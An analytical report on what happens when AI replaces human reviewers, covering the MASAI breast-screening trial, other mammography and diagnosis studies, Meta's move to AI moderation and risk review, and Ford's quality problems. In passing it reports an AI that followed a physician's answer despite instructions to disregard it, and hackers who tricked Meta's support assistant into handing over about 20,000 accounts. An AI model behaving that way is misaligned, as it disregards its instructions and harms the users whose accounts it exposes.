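The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about ten points. Physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see AI advice therefore does not reliably improve results, at least when the AI is good, as it was in this trial, where it scored 87% alone.

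However, the trial did not test how well physicians catch errors. The researchers planted none in the AI's answers, so following the AI was usually sound. The physicians' blind answers did not remain a separate check either, because physicians revised them after reading the AI's. When they revised, their scores on the important decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

The physician's answers also influenced the AI, even though it had instructions to disregard the physician's view. In a sample of 58 cases, the researchers compared the AI's supposedly independent analysis with the physician's first answers. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had received them beforehand, but in only 3% of those where it had answered first. An organisation that wants two independent judgments therefore has to keep the person's answer from the AI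 as well as the AI's from the person.

The insurer must also decide what to do when the clerk and the AI disagree. If the clerk defers to the AI, the blind reading achieves nothing, so someone has to look at the evidence again. Blind reading of every item also takes as much human time as before the AI arrived, which removes most of the saving that made AI attractive. Showing the clerk the AI's verdict first takes less time, but the insurer would then need to measure how many of the AI's errors the clerk still catches.

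## Trials that measured the replacement of a human reader

Breast screening provides the most thorough measurements of what happens when AI takes over part of a reviewer's job. The best evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, and there was no sign that they missed more. But a radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial supports using AI to replace only the second of the two readers.

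### Double reading and the cancers it misses

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that the second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. Double reading takes twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

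Two readers still miss some cancers. An *interval cancer* is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Interval cancers tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. They also reveal cancers that readers missed in scans the screening records list as healthy.

Some interval cancers grow after the scan, so no reader could have caught them. Radiologists who look back at the earlier scans find highly suspicious signs in about 20% to 30% of all interval cancers.

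### How the MASAI trial worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden joined the trial, and 172 opted out. After a radiographer took the images, a computer randomly assigned each woman to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read. This kept the better readers from reading mostly for one group.

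Scans in the AI group went through these steps:

1. An AI system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images first and then turned on marks that showed suspicious areas.
4. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk for further tests, unless the AI had obviously raised a false alarm.
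5. If the AI failed to produce a score, the scan had the usual double reading.

Only 7.2% of scans scored 10, so about 92% of women in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

The researchers also planned a safety check after 80,000 women. Standard screening found about five cancers per 1,000 women, and they could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening found three or fewer. It found 6.1, so they continued.

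### The final results

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in January 2026, after two years of follow-up, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with earlier screening figures from Hernström and colleagues and interval cancer counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

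| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

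The detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. It was 338 out of 420 in the AI group and 262 out of 355 in the control group.

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers fix in advance. Lång and colleagues weighed extra cancers against the work saved and set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than with standard reading. At the control group's rate, that would be about 35 more per 100,000 women.

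The AI group's interval cancer rate was 0.88 times the control group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading passed because even the upper end of that range, the worst case the data reasonably allowed, was below the margin of 1.20.

The trial narrowly showed non-inferiority. With 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been about 1.21. If both groups had had 93, it would have been about 1.33, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority even though the two methods had done equally well.

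The trial also did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. The press release that ecancer published describes a 12% reduction, but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly calls this reduction non-significant. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the data are compatible with anything from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more.

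The margin could also allow avoidable misses to rise by much more than 20%. If 20% to 30% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier scan, radiologists could have caught about 19 to 28 of the control group's 93. A 20% rise would mean about 19 more interval cancers. If all of those had been visible too, avoidable misses would have risen by at least two thirds and might have doubled.

The increase in cancers found at screening is firmer evidence for AI. The AI group's rate was 29% higher (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost no increase in false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the detection rate also rose among women with extremely dense breasts, from 60% to 71.1%.

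Finding more cancers is not always better, because some would never have caused harm. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the 65 extra cancers not matched by a drop in interval cancers. Others are probably cancers that standard reading will find at a later screening, and a few may be harmless. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and both groups had the same number of low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts. This suggests that most of the extra cancers were worth finding, but only later screening rounds can confirm it.

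A system can also do better on average and still miss more cancers of one type. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers in the AI group and 40 in the control group. These cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram and are more likely to appear between screenings. The difference could easily be chance, but a programme that adopts the system should check whether it persists.

### Why this comparison deserves trust

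Four features make MASAI much stronger evidence than a demonstration or a satisfaction survey:

- It compared AI-supported reading with current practice, in the same clinics and over the same months.
- The researchers chose the margin before they had any results, so they could not adjust it to fit.
- The main outcome did not depend on the opinion of either the AI or the screening radiologists. Interval cancers came to light through later diagnoses.
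- There were enough cases. Fewer than two women in 1,000 had an interval cancer, so even 100,000 women produced only 175 of them.

Most organisations would find the third feature the hardest to copy. Sweden has cancer registries that record cancers whether or not screening caught them. The hypothetical insurer has no such register of wrong letters, only customers' complaints.

### What the radiologists still did

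Jessie Gommers, the first author of the final paper, told ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", because at least one radiologist still has to read each scan. The AI gave 3,800 scans the top score of 10, but radiologists recalled only 1,110 women from the whole group. Even among the scans the AI ranked as extra high risk, they recalled only 38.9%. Recalling every woman with a score of 10 would have caused more than four times as many false alarms.

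The trial therefore measured how radiologists and AI performed together. The researchers showed radiologists the AI's scores because they expected them to miss fewer cancers in scans with high scores and raise fewer false alarms over scans with low ones. The results suggest that this did more good than harm, but Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may rely on AI too much as their trust in it grows. The trial did not test whether they became worse at reading scans without it.

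The setting also limits how widely the result applies. All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of mammography machine and one version of one AI system. Most of the radiologists were experienced, and Swedish programmes recall few women by international standards. The trial covered a single screening round, so it cannot show whether AI reduces deaths from breast cancer. The researchers are keeping the images to test newer versions of the software against the known outcomes.

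### Letting AI clear some scans alone

MASAI's data allow a rough estimate of how many cancers screening would miss if nobody read the low-risk scans. At the safety check, 30,464 women in the AI group, about three quarters, had scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists found six cancers among them, out of 244 in the whole group. If AI alone had cleared these women's scans, screening would have missed those six cancers, about 2.5% of the total. The true loss might be larger, because radiologists may have looked less carefully when they knew a score was low.

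Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a trial of 31,301 women in Córdoba, Spain, in which AI classified low-risk scans as normal and two radiologists read the others with its support. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or about seven more recalls for each extra cancer. The researchers had predicted that they would halve the workload without losing detection, according to the trial's registration in CenterWatch's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba (AITIC)*.

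Each scan also had a standard double reading, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* by ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the AI. This is a form of *parallel run*, in which people and AI judge the same items before an organisation removes either. It lets researchers see which cancers the AI would have cleared, while people still read every scan. But researchers can find cancers that both readings missed only by following up for interval cancers.

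An earlier trial at a Stockholm hospital, ScreenTrustCAD, has the same weakness. Among 55,581 women, one radiologist plus AI detected 261 cancers and two radiologists detected 250, according to AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading*. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* notes that AI alone was non-inferior, detecting 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). But the AI worked alone only in the first reading, and two radiologists still discussed the scans it flagged before any woman was recalled.

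*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* studied Google's system in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) and did include later cancers. Researchers ran the AI on 115,973 old mammograms and used 39 months of follow-up to establish who had cancer. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its false alarm rate was 5.7%, compared with the reader's 4.8%. The AI also flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. Both detection rates are lower than MASAI's partly because they describe a single reader and count cancers that appeared over a longer period.

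The researchers then connected the system to 12 live screening sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which the AI flags a scan. So a good detection rate on old data does not guarantee the same rate in a new setting.

Technical failures can matter as much as accuracy. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in Aberdeen diagnosed 106 cancers among 10,889 women in routine screening and another 11 with AI's help. But a coding error in an old computer system kept the images of 4,992 other women, 29.1% of those eligible, from reaching the AI. Human readers still saw those scans, but a programme that relied on AI alone would have needed a way to detect that they had gone unread.

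England is preparing a much larger trial, called EDITH. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026) reports that the trial will test AI in place of the second reader at 30 sites. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it will not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

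### AI alone against physicians in simulated cases

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which AI working without a human partner outscored physicians. The system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of doctors who propose, debate and check diagnoses. MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

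This is direct evidence that AI can outperform generalists on the same cases, judged against known answers. The study also partly addresses the objection in *AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) that 21 physicians in a previous version of the test had worked without textbooks or colleagues. In the new study, physicians without references scored 22%, according to *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a report on a Korean news site. References raised their score by 14 points, which closed less than a quarter of the gap between them and the AI.

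However, the physicians were not the people who would normally handle such cases. 박, citing the technology site TechCrunch, says that hospitals give diagnoses this difficult to specialists or teams. Unlike MASAI, the study therefore does not compare AI with current practice.

The simulation also leaves open how the AI would perform with real patients, who forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and get worse while they wait for tests. The journal's cases all have a diagnosis to find, so they are little help in estimating how often the AI would suspect a rare disease in someone with a minor illness. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

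Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes experiments at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors. Some of the cases were real ones from the hospital's emergency department. In one, the model correctly suggested from the patient's records that lupus, an autoimmune disease, was causing the illness. But doctors had already treated these patients, so the test could not show whether following the AI's advice would have improved their care.

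Microsoft has arranged a study of MAI-DxO with real patients at the same medical center. 박 describes it as under way, while EconoTimes describes it as planned. To be as convincing as MASAI, the study would have to compare the AI with the doctors who normally treat such patients and follow the patients long enough to reveal missed diagnoses.

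## Meta's move from human to AI review

The MASAI researchers fixed their margin in advance, waited two years for missed cancers to come to light and published the counts. Meta has given AI a much larger reviewing job, moderating Facebook and Instagram. It says that it tests AI before switching, and that AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than its human moderators and finds 10% more violations. That may be true, but outsiders cannot tell from two averages which violations Meta now catches and which it has started to miss.

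### Risk reviews for new products

Meta reviews its own products as well as users' posts. Before it launches a feature, it checks whether the feature could violate privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. People used to do almost all of these checks. In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of them, according to internal documents.

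Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team confirms that it has met the requirements and launches the feature. Previously, nothing launched until a risk assessor approved it. People still review some projects, for example when the risks are new or the team wants advice, but the team decides whether to ask for a review.

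This process can miss a risk before any AI is involved, because the questionnaire's writers may not have thought to ask about it or the team may not recognise it in its own work. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that some past self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, another former employee, thought that a company needed more AI to review both quickly and well, but that people needed to check the AI systems.

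Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and was auditing decisions that no person had assessed. The documents showed that it was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Both accounts can be right, since even sensitive areas involve many routine decisions. The key measure is how often the process treats a risky project as routine. Meta's audits could measure this if the auditors assessed a random sample of projects from scratch, but Meta gave no audit results.

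Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's account in a discussion with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said. In his account, people write rules in advance, such as how a product must delete user data, and software applies them. A person reviews anything that the software flags or the rules don't cover. He did confirm the questionnaire and the instant decision. If the system mostly applies written rules, it should be more consistent than people, but it will overlook risks that nobody anticipated when writing the rules or the questionnaire.

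Meta described a larger role for AI the following year. In most cases, AI does a first pass and experts double-check it for accuracy, according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review at Meta* (Protti, 2026). Manual work is to become "the fallback — not the default". The system can compare a proposal with privacy laws from around the world and look for problems while engineers are still writing the code. It may well catch things that people used to miss.

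But Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, gives no figures for the risks that people or AI caught or missed. It is also unclear whether experts check every AI first pass or only some. If they read the AI's answer first, they may overlook much of what it missed, as the physicians who edited AI-drafted messages did. Meta conducts tens of thousands of these reviews a year, so it has plenty of cases for comparing human and AI review.

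### The promise to test moderation first

Meta made a more specific commitment about moderating posts in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), published on 19 March. It promised to switch to AI only where the AI had "consistently performed better than our existing systems in all of our tests". Meta says it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and keeps monitoring each model after deployment. People still write the rules, evaluate the AI and make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account.

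This is a stricter standard than non-inferiority, which would allow AI to be slightly worse. Meta also published three early results:

| Type of violation | What Meta reported | What Meta left out |
|---|---|---|
| Scams to obtain log-in details | AI stopped 5,000 attempts a day that no review team had caught | How many attempts it missed, and its false alarms |
| Adult sexual solicitation | AI caught more than twice as much as people and made over 60% fewer mistakes | The size of the test and the languages it covered |
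| Impersonation of well-known people | User reports fell by 80% | How many fakes users failed to notice |

The result for sexual solicitation is the most informative because it covers both missed violations and mistakes. If AI caught more than twice as many violations as people did, people must have been catching less than half of them, and keeping people as the only reviewers would have been hard to defend.

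However, this result could account for the entire 10% average gain. Suppose people catch 1,000 violations in a test, 100 of which are sexual solicitation. If AI doubles that 100 to 200, the total rises by 10% with no overall gain on the other 900, and AI may do worse on some of them. Meta has not explained whether its average includes sexual solicitation or how it weights different types of violation.

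The case for AI moderation includes benefits besides accuracy. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered about 80 languages. The systems could also spare people from viewing the worst material. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, who chair the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, list both among the potential benefits in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They also urged Meta to publish its test results.

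### How fast Meta switched

Meta expected the transition to take "the next few years", according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), but the transition moved faster than that suggests. On the day of the March announcement, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would soon cut back on outside companies that supply moderators. By June, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, language models had replaced about half of all human review requests. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year.

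These are shares of the work that Meta would otherwise send to people, not of all posts or all staff. The reported target does not imply that nine in ten reviewers will lose their jobs, although the headline *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives that impression.

The change should save Meta billions of dollars a year, according to the Financial Times, though Meta says its reason is quality. The fast pace alone does not show that Meta broke its promise, because a system can pass its tests quickly. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise, 2026) reports that insiders complained that the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance, which Meta rejects.

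Meta also told staff to switch moderation from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. The 13% and 10% figures appeared in the June reports, and Meta gave them again in November as the result of its "latest tests", so outsiders cannot tell whether they apply to Gemini, Muse Spark or both. A good result for one model would not show that the other is as good.

Moderation was part of a wider effort at Meta to replace staff with AI. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Reuters, August 2026) described Project OT, a plan for AI to take over much of the company's daily work. Executives had explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May but stopped planning a second round for November. Internal data had suggested that AI agents were not delivering the productivity gains Meta hoped for, but this doesn't show how accurately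 AI moderates posts.

### What employees and users have noticed

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that AI moderation had gone badly. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the Guardian article, in which one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff. Employees said that the AI often misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that broke no rules. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes an employee who said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake.

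Meta answered with its two averages and pointed out that users can appeal. But Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that people who wrongly lose an account can often appeal only to more AI. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise that people make the final decision on such appeals, unless many users never reach that stage.

The employees can identify kinds of failure that do not show up in an average, but they cannot say how common those failures are. They may also remember the AI's mistakes better than the human mistakes it prevented, as participants did in the experiments on algorithm aversion.

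Counts from outside Meta have similar limits. The monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose about sixfold. The increase could reflect more mistakes, more political events or more people who know where to report a takedown, and some of the takedowns may have been correct.

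Most of these complaints are about false alarms. We would expect that whether or not AI also misses more, because people know immediately when they lose an account, but nobody is notified when Meta fails to remove a scam. A few misses do become visible. In 2026 hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts, which gave the owners good reason to complain. The assistant was helping users rather than moderating posts, but reviewers also have to check who should have access to an account.

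One outside count covers harmful content that stayed online. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. But Meta had loosened its hate speech rules in early 2025, so the count cannot show how much of the rise, if any, is due to AI review.

### How an average can hide a decline

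Meta's 13% could be accurate even if AI has made moderation much worse for some users. Suppose people misjudge 10% of posts of every kind. AI misjudges only 8% of nine tenths of the posts, but 15% of the remaining tenth, which might be in less common languages. For 10,000 posts, the results are:

| | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 posts in common languages | 900 | 720 | 20% fewer |
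| 1,000 posts in other languages | 100 | 150 | 50% more |
| All 10,000 posts | 1,000 | 870 | 13% fewer |

The numbers are invented, and nothing Meta has published shows that this happened, but the average cannot rule it out. The employees' complaints about other languages and Meta's claim of fewer mistakes could both be correct.

Whether such a switch would be worthwhile depends on how much harm each mistake does. Wrongly removing a holiday photo is a nuisance, but missing a call for violence during an election could lead to deaths. AI makes 180 fewer mistakes in the large group and 50 more in the small one. The switch therefore increases total harm if a mistake in the small group does more than 3.6 times (180 ÷ 50) as much harm as one in the large group.

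The figure of 10% more violations has the same problem. Suppose a test contains 950 minor violations and 50 severe ones. People catch 600 violations, of which 570 are minor and 30 are severe. AI catches 660, of which 640 are minor and only 20 are severe. AI has found 10% more violations but missed 30 severe ones, compared with 20 for people.

Meta's promise might protect users against both outcomes. If "all of our tests" includes a separate test for each language and level of severity, AI should fail the tests where it does worse, and people should keep that work. If each test pools many languages, AI could pass every test and still do worse in some languages. Meta has not said which kind of test it uses, and it reports its results "on average".

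A company of Meta's size could afford to test each language separately. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% takes about 680 posts for people and another 680 for AI, by the formula for comparing two samples. Repeating the test in 80 languages would take about 55,000 posts for each, or fewer if people and AI judged the same posts. Testing for rare but severe violations would take more, because Meta would first have to find enough of them.

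An average over time can also hide a short failure. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025. A software fault can affect millions of posts before anyone stops it, compared with a few hundred at most for one tired moderator.

### Who decides what counts as a mistake

Comparing mistakes requires a standard for the right answer, and here Meta chooses both the posts and the people who decide that answer. Its published figures for wrongful removals show how this can work. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people label a sample of the content Meta has acted against. Sometimes two people label the same item and a third settles any disagreement. Meta then reports *precision*, the share of its removals that were correct.

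Precision, the share of removals that were correct, has improved during the move to AI. In the third quarter of 2025, it was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). This supports Meta's claim of fewer mistakes, although the company had also been trying to reduce wrongful removals in other ways since January 2025.

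In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, Nightingale reports over 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day in total. If AI made 13% fewer of these mistakes, users would face about 75,000 fewer wrongful removals a day.

Precision measures only how many of the posts Meta removed were actual violations. A system that removed a few blatant violations and left everything else online would have nearly perfect precision but miss most violations. To learn what AI misses, Meta would have to label posts that nobody removed. It must have done something like this to calculate that AI finds 10% more violations, but it has not explained how it chose those posts. If it used only posts that users or older software had flagged, the test would leave out violations that neither had noticed.

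The choice of labellers also affects the test. The Decoder reports that Meta's models learned from past decisions by human reviewers. If those reviewers routinely misread a dialect, the models may have learned to misread it too. Labellers with the same training as the reviewers could then mark the shared mistake as correct, and the test would overstate the AI's accuracy, as the faulty answer key did for one model in Ahuja's study. People who know the dialect and have not seen either decision would be better labellers.

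### When AI also measures what moderation missed

Meta has long published a measure of missed violations called prevalence, the share of all content views that are of violating content. Meta measures it by taking a sample of what people saw and labeling the violations. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Facebook (2021) called prevalence its most important metric, since it shows how much violating content people see "because we missed it".

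Prevalence is a useful but incomplete measure. It covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for over 90% of views and leaves out private messages, according to Meta's *Prevalence metric*. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes that Facebook's exact methods are unclear to outsiders. Prevalence can also rise when people post more harmful material, even if moderators catch the same share.

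The published figure also depends on how well the labellers do their work. Suppose 1,000 of every million views are of violating content, a true prevalence of 0.10%. Labellers who recognise 80% of those views will report 0.08%. If better training raises their detection rate to 90%, they will report 0.09%, and the platform will appear to have got worse. If less careful labellers recognise only 60%, they will report 0.06%, and the platform will appear to have improved. Labellers who wrongly flag just one harmless view in 10,000 will add about 0.01 percentage points to the figure.

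Meta's own figures have moved for this reason. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), the company said that better measurement had raised the reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram, with no real increase in views. Several figures then rose in the third quarter, largely because Meta had changed its reviewers' training and workflow, which affected how they labelled the samples. Later changes had a variety of explanations:

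| Published prevalence | Before | After | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram, late 2025 | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | Changes in reviewer training and workflow |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook, late 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook, first half of 2026 | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
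| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook, first half of 2026 | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |

Meta deserves credit for disclosing that the training changes made its figures look worse. The disclosure also shows that a change in labelling raised the Instagram figure by about half, although people were not necessarily seeing more nudity than before.

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. The next enforcement report showed the fall in nudity on Facebook. Meta credits language models in the report's overview with improving enforcement but does not mention their role in measurement. The fall, about 0.03 percentage points, is slightly smaller than the rise on Instagram that Meta had attributed to changes in labelling. AI may well have removed more nudity, but outsiders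 cannot rule out that a change in labelling produced some of the fall.

Using AI both to moderate posts and to measure the prevalence of violations adds the risk that both models will miss the same posts. The violating posts that people still see are largely the ones moderation failed to catch. If a similar model labels the sample used to measure prevalence, it may miss them too, which would lower the published figure. Meta has not said how similar its moderation and measurement models are.

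AI labelling can still improve measurement by making larger and more frequent samples affordable. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe such a method for Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They argue that platforms need frequent measurements to spot new harms and judge whether their responses work. Meta could show the effect of its own change by having people and AI label the same sample separately and publishing both results.

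Meta could also let outsiders examine its methods without making private posts public. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes how the company gave outside experts confidential details of its sampling and labelling of violations so they could assess whether its published measures were accurate and meaningful. Similar access today would let experts check whether AI also does better in less common languages and on the most severe violations.

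## Companies that replaced staff with AI and changed course

Meta maintains that AI moderates better than people do. Three other companies have admitted disappointment: the carmaker Ford with its quality systems, Commonwealth Bank of Australia with a voice bot, and the Swedish payments company Klarna with the quality of its AI-led customer service. Only Ford's case is mainly about finding errors, and its executives claimed less than many headlines suggested. None of the three has published how many errors its people or its AI caught.

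### What Ford's executives said

In June 2026, Ford came first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality by the market research firm JD Power (2026). That week Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that Ford had mistakenly thought introducing AI and giving it the company's design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product, according to Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark*. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, told Bloomberg that the automated quality systems had not produced the expected results, as Quartz (2026) reports. Ford had added about 350 veteran specialists over three years.

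Many reporters linked these remarks to the AI cameras that inspect parts on Ford's assembly lines. CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* states that 900 cameras missed defects that experienced engineers caught. But Poon was talking about design requirements, which suggests the remarks were about a different tool. A camera can show whether a hose is properly connected, but not whether the engineers chose one strong enough for the job. Ford has not said how many faults either kind of system missed.

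### Who the 350 specialists were

Despite its headline, The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) describes the 350 as rehired, newly hired or promoted. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, describes them as a mix of former Ford employees and people from its suppliers. Ford later told the car site Motor1 that it had added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Rosenholtz added that statement to the top of *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* but left in a summary saying that Ford had rehired all 350. Some of them had therefore never left Ford, some had never worked there, and Ford has not said how many came back.

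Ford (2026) says in a press release that it has roughly 300 veterans in vehicle engineering, whom it calls "internal auditors". They have no daily production duties. Before a design reaches the factory, they run compulsory weekly reviews to find parts that might fail. They also train younger engineers and rework the AI tools. Their job is therefore to catch design mistakes rather than badly fitted parts, but Ford does not say how many they have caught.

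### Whether Ford removed people because of AI

The headline of Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI* makes the strongest claim, and Fox 2 Detroit's *Ford AI challenges* refers to "AI-related layoffs". No executive quoted in these reports said that Ford had replaced engineers with AI or laid them off because of it. Poon said that many veterans had left before Ford could use their knowledge to improve its AI, which CBT News reported as Ford letting them go.

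In June 2023, Ford began cutting several hundred engineers and other salaried staff, a year after a round of about 3,000 job cuts. Associated Press' *Ford cutting several hundred white-collar jobs to reduce cost* (2023) gives costs and the move to electric cars as the reasons. The three years of recruiting veterans began at about the same time, so Ford may have been losing experience through the cuts while hiring to regain it.

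There is also no good evidence that Ford replaced its factory inspectors with AI. Reuters reported in 2023 that Ford's Kentucky Truck Plant had added 300 quality inspectors. WardsAuto (2026) reported that Ford added another 203 for a later launch there, along with six times as many AI inspection tools as it had used for the previous launch of that model. Ford may have cut inspectors elsewhere.

The exaggerated version of the story is already in a public database of AI failures. OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026) classifies it as an AI incident, on the grounds that defects in the cars were "a direct consequence of AI system use". Anyone counting the database's entries will include it as harm caused by AI, although Ford has not traced any particular defect to an AI system.

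### Other explanations for Ford's defects and recovery

Ford's quality problems began before most of its AI inspection. In mid-2024, unexpectedly high warranty costs on vehicles from before 2021 hurt its profits, according to The Bend Bulletin's *How Ford is using AI, augmented-reality and 3D printing to improve quality* (2024). Ford began working with IBM on the camera system in 2020, so the cameras could have checked few of those vehicles.

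Noble interviewed Galhotra for *Ford had a record-breaking recall year* five months before the press briefing. Galhotra said that at the start of Ford's quality drive, the problems came in roughly equal parts from design, manufacturing and suppliers. The article mentions AI and cameras only as part of the remedy. This suggests that AI was at most one cause among several, which is consistent with Poon because over-reliance on AI could have let design faults through.

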